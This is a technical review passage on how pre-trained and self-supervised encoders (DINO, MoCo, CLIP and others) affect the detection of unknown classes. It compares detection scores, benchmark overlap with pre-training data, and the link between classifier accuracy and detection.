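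The other, ReSCOPED, uses the neighbourhood of each input. It trains a small network to remove noise from the representations of known inputs. For each test input, this network estimates the direction s in which representations become more common, and how sharply that direction changes nearby, κ. The ratio ‖s‖²/κ is similar for most known inputs, so an unusual value marks an outlier.

Before testing on the small-image datasets, Barkley and colleagues shrank all images to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them, so a detector could not rely on blur. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for four frozen transformers of the same size, with the CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes.

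| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-100 unknown | House numbers unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.869 | 0.942 |
| DINOv1 | 0.895 | 0.761 |
| DINOv2 | 0.952 | 0.829 |
| DINOv3 | 0.923 | 0.990 |

The DINO encoders learn by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself produces for a different view of the same image. DINOv2 also trains the network to predict the representations of masked patches, rather than their pixels (*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, 2026).

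All three self-supervised encoders detected the new classes of CIFAR-100 better than the supervised one. In MOOD's fine-tuned networks, by contrast, supervised pre-training did better than either pretext task alone. One possible reason for the CIFAR-100 result is that a supervised encoder discards features its own labels do not need. However, the encoders also differ in their training data, so the table is not enough to confirm this explanation.

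DINOv3 then improved steadily with size, including on harder tests with 200 known ImageNet classes. The unknown classes in these tests came from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of classes that resemble ImageNet's.

| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | ImageNet-200 known, SSB-hard unknown | ImageNet-200 known, NINCO unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
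| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

With the large encoder, ReSCOPED performed almost as well as the Mahalanobis distance (0.969, 0.855 and 0.910). With the small encoder, it scored on average 0.093 lower than the Mahalanobis distance on the two harder tests. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the encoder improves, at least for these two detectors.

They also found progress on text, using requests to a digital assistant as the known data and requests of new types as the unknown. The frozen language model Qwen3 reached 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.903 with 4 billion, while the best fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and smaller model, reached 0.821. Detecting new types of request is much closer to open set recognition than detecting texts from another source, so Uppaal's result for the frozen RoBERTa no longer describes what frozen language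 models can do.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning has become unnecessary. Barkley and colleagues compare new frozen encoders with old fine-tuned ones, but never fine-tune DINOv3 or Qwen3. Fine-tuned networks still scored higher in one of the harder image tests, with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown. The large frozen DINOv3 reached 0.943 with ReSCOPED, while supervised transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had reached 0.955 and 0.962 five years earlier, and MOOD reached 0.983. All three fine-tuned networks benefited from outside labels.

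Pre-training without labels can still include images of the unknown classes. DINOv2's 142 million training images came from ImageNet-21k, a collection of landmarks, and web images that looked similar to those in the first two sources. The training set almost certainly includes pictures of CIFAR-100's classes.

A frozen encoder also cannot label the inputs it accepts, so researchers usually add a linear layer on top. This worked poorly for RoBERTa, where Uppaal and colleagues got 61% accuracy on texts from the known classes with linear probing, compared with 86% from fine-tuning the whole model. DINOv2 seems to lose much less. Janiak and colleagues report 83.0% for it on ImageNet-1k, close to the 83.5% of a fine-tuned masked autoencoder.

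### Which pretext task produces the best encoder?

Janiak and colleagues compared 22 pre-trained transformers, with ImageNet-1k known and five outlier collections, among them NINCO, SSB-hard and iNaturalist. They computed the class means from labelled ImageNet-1k images for every network, whether or not it had trained on those labels. They also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance from the overall mean μ₀:

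relative score = min_k [(z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)]

where C₀ measures the variation of all known inputs around μ₀. The subtraction cancels directions in which the known classes do not differ from each other. This removes irrelevant variation, but it can also remove the evidence. In the earlier example with centroids at (0,0) and (10,0), the overall mean is (5,0) and the overall variances are 29 and 0.25. The unknown input at (0,2) is at a distance of 16.9 from the overall mean, so its relative score is 16 − 16.9 = −0.9. The known input at (3,0) gets 2.25 − 0.14 = 2.1 and now looks like the outlier.

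The table gives the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over the five collections, so lower is better. EVA02 is a transformer pre-trained by masked image modelling. All the networks are the same size except the one marked "large".

| Network | Labels used in training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | None | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| EVA02 | None | 53.4% | 44.0% |
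| EVA02 | ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-1k | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Supervised | ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| Supervised | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| Supervised, large | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 25.3% | 26.9% |

Among the encoders trained without labels, DINOv2 did far better than the masked-only EVA02 with the ordinary distance and slightly better with the relative distance. With the ordinary distance, it also did about as well as a supervised network of the same size trained on the known classes. The large supervised network did better than all of them.

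*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise found that DINOv2 was a strong detector without fine-tuning. It suggests that the masked task captures fine detail while the other part of the training keeps different images apart. This is plausible and would explain why masking alone does so poorly before fine-tuning. But DINOv2 trained on roughly ten times as many images as EVA02, and neither study separates the effect of the task from the effect of the data.

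The ranking changes again with the score. BEiT v2 is a masked model later trained on ImageNet-21k labels. Scaling every representation to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance lowered its average false positive rate across the five collections from 43.6% to 29.8%, but made DINOv2 slightly worse. With the highest class score as the detector, BEiT v2 averaged 25.8%, the best result for any network of its size. DINOv2's best average was 28.9%, with ViM. MOOD also used masked pre-training followed by training on ImageNet-21k labels, so this combination still performs well, with the same doubt about which classes were unknown.

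New classes that resemble the known ones remain hard for all these encoders to detect. On SSB-hard, Janiak and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 77.3% for DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis distance and 60.7% for the large supervised network.

Their results also allow a comparison among models that used no outside data. The masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, which pre-trains on the ImageNet-1k images before learning their labels, had an average false positive rate of 43.5%. Two transformers of the same size that learned only from the ImageNet-1k labels had rates of 43.3% and 45.7%. The pretext task made little difference when the images and labels were the same, which suggests that much of the newer encoders' advantage comes from their larger image collections.

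## Do unknown classes that resemble the pre-training data become harder to detect?

A larger image collection is also more likely to contain the classes that a detector should later reject. An encoder trained on many images of toasters may represent them distinctly, which would make them easy to reject. But it may also have learned so many features that some toasters share a few with a known class, which would make them harder to reject.

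Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested which of these happens. They use the name PT-OOD ("pre-trained OOD") for images that resemble the pre-training data in both appearance and class but belong to none of the known classes. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), lists PT-OOD detection as a separate task.

### Frozen encoders and ImageNet classes

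The main experiment has three steps:

1. Take an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, either with the labels or with a self-supervised task, and freeze it.
2. Train a linear layer on the labelled known classes, such as those of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.
3. Use the maximum softmax probability to separate known test images from images of ImageNet classes, with about 1,000 of each.

The ImageNet images came from validation and test data, so the encoders had trained on the same classes but not on the same images. The main set, ImageNet-30, has 30 classes. Miyai and colleagues removed the ones that overlapped with the known classes, such as airliners and ambulances when the known classes came from CIFAR-10.

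The self-supervised encoders all learn by matching views of the same image. MoCo v2 is contrastive, BYOL and DINO use self-distillation, iBOT adds the prediction of masked patches to DINO's task, and SwAV matches the views' cluster assignments. Miyai and colleagues left out masked autoencoders, which classify poorly with linear probing, so the results do not cover reconstruction tasks.

The table gives the AUROC. The scenes are LSUN photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged, which makes them look unlike ImageNet images.

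| Encoder | CIFAR-10 known, scenes | CIFAR-10 known, ImageNet-30 | CIFAR-100 known, scenes | CIFAR-100 known, ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 0.903 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 0.865 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.717 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 0.876 | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.492 |
| Small transformer, labels | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.739 | 0.895 |
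| Small transformer, iBOT | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 0.555 |
| Small transformer, DINO | 0.869 | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.566 |

On the ImageNet classes, every self-supervised encoder did much worse than the supervised encoder of the same design. On the scenes, the gaps were far smaller, and iBOT and DINO beat the supervised transformer when CIFAR-100 was the known dataset. An AUROC of 0.86 from 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images has a standard error of about 0.008, so sampling error could explain some of the small gaps but not the large ones.

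The pattern was the same when the known classes came from photographs of ordinary size instead of CIFAR's tiny ones. When the known classes were the dishes in Food-101 and the unknown classes came from ImageNet-30, the AUROC was 0.936 for the supervised ResNet-50 and 0.687 for MoCo v2. When the known classes were the objects in Caltech-101 and the unknown classes were another 20 from ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.975 for the supervised ResNet-50 and 0.854 for MoCo v2.

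These results show that the pre-training method matters more for detecting ImageNet classes than for detecting other unknowns. They are weaker evidence that classes resembling the pre-training data are harder to detect. The ImageNet classes were easier to detect than the scenes with the supervised encoders, but much harder with MoCo v2. The two sets of images also differ in more than their resemblance to the pre-training data, so the MoCo v2 result may have other causes.

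### Clusters and scatter

Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to where the representations of the unknown images lie. Supervised pre-training pulls toaster images into a compact cluster outside the regions that the linear layer assigns to known classes. Self-supervised pre-training doesn't force images of one class together, so the toaster images scatter and some land in a known class's region.

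A small example shows how this could affect the softmax score. Suppose the linear layer uses only the first of two features, with v_A − v_B = 2z₁, and the known images lie around (2,0) for class A and (−2,0) for class B.

| Image | Representation | Highest probability | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of A | (2,0) | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unknown, in a cluster between the classes | (0,10) | 0.50 | 10.2 |
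| Unknown, scattered | (3,10) | 0.998 | 10.0 |

The softmax score detects the clustered image but not the scattered one. A distance-based score would detect both, because both are far from all the known images.

The explanation is plausible, but Miyai and colleagues support it with a sketch and did not measure how the unknown classes were distributed. Compactness alone is also not enough, because every image in a tight cluster at (3,10) would be mistaken for a known class under the softmax score. For the explanation to hold, supervised pre-training must also tend to place the clusters between the known classes, perhaps because the model has already learned to keep 1,000 classes apart.

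Replacing the linear layer with a three-layer network reduced the supervised encoder's advantage over SwAV. With CIFAR-10 known, the supervised encoder's AUROC on ImageNet-30 fell from 0.958 to 0.848, while SwAV's fell only from 0.811 to 0.794. With CIFAR-100 known, the two were nearly equal, at 0.722 and 0.720. The advantage therefore depends on both the encoder and the classifier on top of it.

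MoCo v2 sometimes did worse than chance, which scatter also does not easily explain. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its AUROC with the energy score was 0.349, so the ImageNet images tended to get higher class scores than the known images. The length of the representations may be the cause. Tack and colleagues found that contrastive training gives longer vectors to images like those in the training set, which for MoCo v2 are ImageNet images. A linear layer tends to produce larger scores for longer vectors. If so, resemblance to the pre-training data would itself make an unknown image harder to reject. Miyai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

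### Labels for the unknown classes

The comparison also favours the supervised encoders because they had trained on roughly 1,200 labelled images of each "unknown" class. MOOD's ImageNet-21k labels raised the same problem.

Another test by Miyai and colleagues indicates how much these labels matter. The known classes come from CIFAR-10, and the unknown ones are iNaturalist species and SUN scenes, shown in ordinary sharp photographs that contain no ImageNet-1k classes. All the encoders are ResNet-50s.

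| Pre-training | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.958 | 0.873 | 0.899 |
| BYOL | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.884 |
| SwAV | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.694 | 0.738 | 0.787 |

The supervised encoder lost most of its lead over BYOL and SwAV when it had no labels for the unknown classes. BYOL averaged 0.860 over iNaturalist and SUN, the same as its score on ImageNet-30, so the supervised encoder's lead over BYOL shrank only because the supervised encoder did worse. SwAV and MoCo v2 averaged about 0.07 higher on iNaturalist and SUN than on ImageNet-30. Familiar classes may therefore have been harder for these two encoders to detect, although the image sets could also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

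Other studies support the view that labelled overlap makes detection easier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 networks using ImageNet-1k as the known data. When the unknown classes came from ImageNet-21k, the AUROC of the softmax score rose sharply for the best networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, while their accuracy on known classes barely changed.

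*In or Out?* comes closer to a controlled test. It introduces NINCO, a set of hand-checked images from 64 unknown classes, and separates the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k from those that don't. It tests seven of its network designs both with and without ImageNet-21k pre-training. The table shows how much pre-training lowered the false positive rate, averaged over these seven designs. The false positive rate here is the share of unknown images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known ones.

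| Score | Classes in ImageNet-21k | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |

Pre-training helped more on the overlapping classes for all seven designs with the softmax score, but helped less on them for six of the seven with the Mahalanobis distance. *In or Out?* reports no substantial difference between the groups and advises caution because one group has only nine classes. But the averages suggest that the effect of overlap may depend on the outlier score, even for networks with similar pre-training.

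### Fine-tuning the whole network

The gap between encoders nearly disappeared when Miyai and colleagues updated all the weights instead of only the linear layer. The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and ImageNet-30 as the unknown classes.

| Encoder | Linear layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 0.958 | 0.971 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 0.860 | 0.957 |
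| ResNet-50, SwAV | 0.811 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 0.694 | 0.930 |
| Small transformer, labels | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| Small transformer, DINO | 0.800 | 0.991 |

MoCo v2's deficit fell from 0.264 to 0.041, and DINO's from 0.182 to 0.003. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases what the encoder learned about the ImageNet classes. Forgetting could make the encoders more alike, but it doesn't explain why they all improved, including the supervised ones. Fine-tuning may also gather the known classes into compact groups and shrink the regions where the network assigns high confidence, which can't happen when the encoder is frozen.

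The test covers only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that the weakness occurs mainly with linear probing. Jia and Chan fine-tune the whole encoder, and their pre-training never includes the unknown classes, so this problem should not affect their results.

### Nearest-neighbour scores

The other remedy keeps the encoder frozen and ignores the linear layer when detecting unknowns. The nearest-neighbour score scales every representation to length 1 and measures the distance from the test input to its k-th nearest training example:

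score = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z is the scaled representation of the input and z_(k) that of the neighbour. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. Unlike the centroid rule, this score still works if a known class forms several clusters, because an input needs to be close to only a few members. The cost is a search through the training set for every input.

The table shows the AUROC with the softmax score and then with the nearest-neighbour score, for frozen ResNet-50s.

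| Known and unknown classes | Labels | BYOL | SwAV | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-30 | 0.958 → 1.000 | 0.860 → 1.000 | 0.811 → 1.000 | 0.694 → 1.000 |
| Caltech-101, 20 ImageNet classes | 0.975 → 0.979 | 0.948 → 0.974 | 0.921 → 0.962 | 0.854 → 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.883 → 0.816 | 0.866 → 0.838 | 0.850 → 0.805 | 0.848 → 0.770 |

The perfect scores in the first row probably have little to do with new classes. The enlarged CIFAR images are blurry and the ImageNet images are sharp, so blur alone could separate them.

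A detail of the CIFAR-100 experiment supports this suspicion. After removing overlapping classes, Miyai and colleagues kept 13 ImageNet classes as unknown. One of these was digital clocks, although CIFAR-100 has a clock class. A detector that responded only to new classes should have accepted many of the clocks. The nearest-neighbour score still reached 1.000 with all four encoders, so it must have rejected them.

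When both sets of images were blurry, as in the last row, the nearest-neighbour score did worse than softmax with every encoder. The Caltech-101 row is the best evidence for the nearest-neighbour score, because both sets are ordinary photographs. There it raised MoCo v2's result by 0.110 and reduced its deficit from 0.122 to 0.016, but it added almost nothing for the supervised encoder.

ViM performed best overall when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset. It reached 1.000 on ImageNet-30 and between 0.896 and 0.908 on CIFAR-100 with all four encoders. Miyai and colleagues used these same test sets to pick it as the best of twelve scores, so its lead may be slightly inflated. Still, with ViM it made almost no difference whether the encoder was pre-trained with labels or with a pretext task.

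Nearest-neighbour scores perform less well on larger tasks. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this score with DINOv2, using ImageNet-1k as the known classes and species, scenes and textures as the outliers. The average AUROC was 0.922, and the threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepted 28% of the outliers. The score can also perform poorly after fine-tuning. *In or Out?* found that, for a fine-tuned transformer, it had a higher false positive rate than softmax on both groups of classes.

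The representations often contain more information than these scores use. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of known and unknown images, which requires examples of the unknowns. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC on new classes from ImageNet-21k was a little below 0.95, and every ordinary detection score did worse. Much of the difference disappeared when they kept only the directions that worked best for those unknowns. But the best directions for one set of unknowns worked poorly for others, so nobody could choose them before seeing the unknown classes.

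### CLIP and the names of unknown classes

CLIP learns to match 400 million web images with their captions, so almost any ordinary photograph may resemble something in its pre-training data. As before, Miyai and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a linear layer on top.

| Known classes and encoder | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, labels | 0.958 | 0.873 | 0.899 |
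| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.659 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer, labels | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer, CLIP | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.611 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer, OpenCLIP | 0.735 | 0.801 | 0.731 |

CLIP did badly on all three sets, which fits the idea that images like those in the pre-training data scatter into regions occupied by known classes. But OpenCLIP, which trained on about two billion images, did better than CLIP on all three. If exposure to similar images were the main cause, OpenCLIP's larger training set should have made detection harder. Using nearest neighbours again raised the scores on ImageNet-30, to 0.989 with CIFAR-10 known and almost 1.000 with CIFAR-100 known, though the same doubt about blur applies. With Caltech-101 known, the score rose from 0.864 to 0.904.

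CLIP can also classify without a linear layer, by comparing an image with the names of the classes. This makes it possible to use the encoder's knowledge of unknown classes for detection. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested a score called NegLabel, which adds names of classes outside the known set:

s = Σ_known a / (Σ_known a + Σ_other a), with a = exp(cosine similarity / 0.01)

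A low s marks an outlier. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to one known name and 0.20 to another. The softmax probability of the first name is then 0.99, and the detector accepts the image. If the list also contains a name with a similarity of 0.28, s falls to about 0.05, and the detector rejects the image.

The table gives the false positive rate for eight models of this kind, with ImageNet-1k as the known classes.

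| Names available | Average | SigLIP 2, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Known classes and similar ones suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Known classes and the true names of the unknown ones | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Familiarity with the unknown classes clearly helped here, provided the detector had their names. The last row is a limit rather than a practical method, since a system given all the names in advance would have no unknown classes. Suggested names help in practice, but even the best model accepted half of the unknown images.

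### Overlap as a problem for evaluation

Pre-training data can contain near-identical copies of the test images, as well as other images of the same classes. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) looked for such copies and found that a CLIP-type model's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on ImageNet images that had them than on images that didn't. Images that appear many times on the web may also be easier to classify, so the copies may not explain the whole difference. The comparison measured classification, not detection of unknown classes. The effect of copies on detection could depend on whether they show known or unknown classes.

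Taking new pictures is one way to keep copies of pre-training images out of a test set. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, warn that outliers from ImageNet-21k can inflate the scores of networks pre-trained on it. Their dataset contains 3.1 million photographs of objects from 444 classes, mostly food, falling through an industrial sorting machine. No web collection contained these pictures when current encoders were trained. But a large collection surely contains other pictures of almonds and wheat, so the dataset excludes images an encoder has seen more reliably than it excludes classes the encoder has seen.

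Benchmarks can be contaminated without any pre-training. *In or Out?* found that 59.5% of the images it sampled from a commonly used set of "unknown" places showed something from a known class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes the reverse error, in which a class counts as unknown although its images remain in the data used to fit the detector. This can make the detector rank unknown images below known ones. Correcting either error does not remove the overlap with pre-training data.

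Taking the unknown images from the same source as the known ones removes another misleading cue. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet-1k's validation set for mislabelled images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes and found 655 images from 522 other classes. The table gives each network's best result among 21 detection scores.

| Network | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen, 6.7 billion parameters | 64.4% | 0.810 |
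| DINOv2, frozen, 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 0.775 |
| EVA02, fine-tuned, 305 million | 65.0% | 0.842 |
| Supervised transformer, fine-tuned, 87 million | 69.0% | 0.814 |

The frozen self-supervised encoders had no clear advantage over much smaller fine-tuned networks. All four accepted most of the unknown images, whereas EVA02 had a false positive rate of 16.9% on NINCO. The common source may partly explain this. The selection also made the images hard, because human annotators had mistaken each of them for a known class.

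This benchmark cannot show whether familiarity hurts, because the pre-training collections probably include many of the 522 classes. A direct test would be to pre-train the same encoder twice, once on all of ImageNet and once without the classes that will serve as unknowns, replacing their images with others to keep the amount of data the same. The difference in how well the two encoders detect those classes would isolate the effect of having seen them. Repeating the test using labels for pre-training, and again using a pretext task, would show whether any harm is specific to self-supervised pre-training. None of these studies ran such a test. Pre-training large encoders twice takes a lot of compute, but ImageNet-1k would be large enough for a first test.

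## Is the gain more than a better classifier would give?

Even when the pre-training data contain no unknown classes, pre-training may improve detection simply by producing a better classifier for the known classes. Better classifiers may detect unknown classes better, however they were trained. If so, longer training or more varied images would work as well as a pretext task. This could explain the gain from CSI, which came with higher accuracy.

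### Accuracy and detection rise together

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze and colleagues trained a plain cross-entropy classifier and two versions of ARPL, a specialised method, on the usual benchmarks with held-out classes. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Part of that correlation reflects dataset difficulty, because the figure pools several datasets. Digits are easy both to classify and to screen for unknown classes, while TinyImageNet is hard for both tasks.

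An experiment that uses only TinyImageNet avoids this problem. With 20 known and 180 unknown classes, Vaze and colleagues improved the training of one small network step by step and averaged the results over five splits. Each row of the table builds on the one above it.

| Change | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, softmax score | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| Largest class score instead of softmax | 64.3% | 0.696 |
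| 200 epochs, gradually shrinking updates | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| More varied image transformations | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Small updates at the start | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

The largest class score, max v_j, keeps information that softmax removes. Class scores of 2 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of −5 and −7, but the largest score is 2 in the first case and −5 in the second. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes.

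Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across all the settings tested, but they did not rise in proportion. Doubling the training time and changing the update schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 0.052 of AUROC, while label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy and nearly as much AUROC (0.046). Label smoothing must have improved detection in some way that accuracy does not measure.

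Most earlier papers quoted a softmax baseline of 0.577 on this benchmark. Vaze and colleagues traced this figure to networks trained for only 30 epochs, so much of the published progress was measured against a poorly trained classifier. The next table compares the old baseline with their new one. ARPL+CS, the stronger version of ARPL, learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, and also trains on generated images that stand in for unknown classes.

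| Benchmark | Softmax, as published | Softmax, retrained | Largest class score, retrained | ARPL+CS, as published | ARPL+CS, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.782 | 0.825 |

When trained equally well, the plain classifier and the specialised method performed almost identically. On CIFAR-10, the retrained softmax classifier also scores higher than C2AE, which reached 0.895. C2AE's apparent gain of more than 0.2 came from a comparison with the old baseline.

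Vaze and colleagues suggest that a more accurate network is also better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and so should be less confident about new classes. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes and doesn't guarantee low confidence on others. Their measurements better support a second explanation, based on the length of the network's representations. During training on CIFAR-10, the representations of known images grew much longer than those of unknown ones. Cross-entropy encourages long representations for images that the network classifies easily and shorter ones for images it classifies with less certainty, and unknown images tend to resemble the less certain ones.

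### How strong were the baselines in the pre-training studies?

Jia and Chan's networks had a lot of room for this kind of improvement. With cross-entropy on MNIST, they reached an AUROC of 0.926 without pre-training and 0.952 with DTAE, while the retrained classifier reached 0.986 with softmax and 0.993 with the largest class score. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached 0.580 without pre-training and 0.618 with DTAE, while the retrained classifier reached 0.901 with softmax and 0.936 with the largest class score.

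The CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable, because Jia and Chan removed the colour. MNIST has no colour to remove, and both groups used six known and four unknown digits, so that comparison is closer. But Jia and Chan's network had two convolutional layers and represented each image with six numbers, while Vaze and colleagues' network had nine and used 128 numbers. The splits, the outlier scores and the image transformations differed too.

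The comparison shows that ordinary changes to the network, training and score can plausibly add more than DTAE did. DTAE might still improve the stronger network, but nobody appears to have tried combining them, and on MNIST there would be almost no room left to measure a gain.

### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested whether networks with equal accuracy detect unknown classes equally well, as they would if only accuracy mattered. They used 56 networks of the same design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1k but by different methods. These methods included image transformations, self-supervised tasks, adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network) and modern recipes that maximise accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 outlier scores to each network and tested it on eight outlier sets, from classes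 that resemble ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial images.

Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and declined slightly above that. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all networks. Most of the low-accuracy networks were adversarially trained, so the initial improvement may be due more to adversarial training than to accuracy in general.

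The supplement lists networks with nearly the same accuracy but very different average AUROCs. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, and AugMix combines several altered versions of one image.

| Training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 75.3% | 0.841 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 75.3% | 0.875 |
| Labels, with a bias towards texture | 75.3% | 0.890 |
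| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 0.790 |
| Labels, MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| Labels, AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |

A gap of 0.107 between two networks whose accuracy differs by 0.3 points is hard to explain if a detector needs only a good classifier. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation such as MixUp compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest class scores, so known and unknown images overlap more.

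However, these results give little support to pretext tasks. The best self-supervised network, SimCLRv2, had an accuracy of 75.0% and an AUROC of 0.880. A network trained with labels on restyled images had a slightly higher AUROC (0.884) and a slightly lower accuracy (74.7%). Lengthening the pre-training of MoCo v3 from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% but its AUROC only from 0.841 to 0.856.

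The self-supervised encoders stayed frozen, and only a classification layer was trained on the labels. Full fine-tuning might have improved their detection, as it did in Miyai and colleagues' tests. Because there is only one network per recipe, and Krumpl and colleagues tuned some of the scores on a validation set that included outliers, small differences between rows deserve little weight.

Krumpl and colleagues present their result as a correction to Vaze and colleagues, who varied the network design in their ImageNet tests. The two studies are fairly consistent if better training helps a weak network but stops helping as the network improves. Jia and Chan's small networks are probably weak enough to benefit, so a better classifier is the most plausible rival explanation for their gain. However, the 76% turning point applies to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and nobody has located one for small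 greyscale images.

### Why accuracy affects some scores more than others

Some of the link between accuracy and AUROC is simple arithmetic. A network is usually less confident about known images that it misclassifies, so the softmax score tends to mistake them for unknown ones. If a is the accuracy, the AUROC splits into

AUROC = a · A_correct + (1 − a) · A_wrong

where A_correct compares unknown images only with correctly classified known images, and A_wrong only with misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts and averaged them over the 56 networks.

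| Score | A_correct | A_wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM (feature statistics from many layers) | 0.897 | 0.897 |

With these values, the softmax score's AUROC rises from 0.852 at 76% accuracy to 0.861 at 80%, although the network is no better at separating unknown images from either group. The same rise in accuracy would not change the AUROC with GRAM.

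This effect probably explains only part of the improvement on TinyImageNet. Accuracy rose by 19.9 points between the second row of that table and label smoothing. If the gap between A_correct and A_wrong was 0.23, as in Krumpl's softmax results, this effect accounts for 0.046 of the 0.134 gain in AUROC, about a third. The rest must come from better separation within the two groups.

### When a pretext task cannot reveal a new class

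A pretext task can also fail in a way that more training can't fix. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a detector trained without labels must fail if the features its pretext task requires are independent of the classes. They call this label blindness.

The proof uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero if the two are independent. Suppose an input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The pretext target t depends only on x₁, and the class y only on x₂. The encoder learns a representation z that keeps everything needed to predict t and minimises

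L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; t)

The first term penalises all information in z, and the second rewards information about the target, with β setting the balance.

For example, suppose each image shows one of eight symbols and an arrow pointing in one of four directions, with all combinations equally common. The class is the symbol, and the pretext task is to name the arrow's direction. The arrow carries 2 bits of information and the symbol carries 3.

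1. A representation that records only the arrow has a loss of 2 − 2β.
2. A representation that records both has a loss of 5 − 2β. This is higher for every β, so the best encoder drops the symbol.
3. Training on only six of the symbols changes nothing, because the arrow directions are equally common with every symbol.
4. Images with the two unknown symbols therefore receive the same distribution of representations as the known images. Any score computed from the representation has an AUROC of 0.5.

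The result depends on the encoder discarding everything the task does not need. The pretext losses of SimCLR and RotNet do not penalise extra information, but Yang and colleagues argue from earlier work that deep networks compress their inputs anyway. Real encoders compress imperfectly, and SimCLR's representation still contains rotation information.

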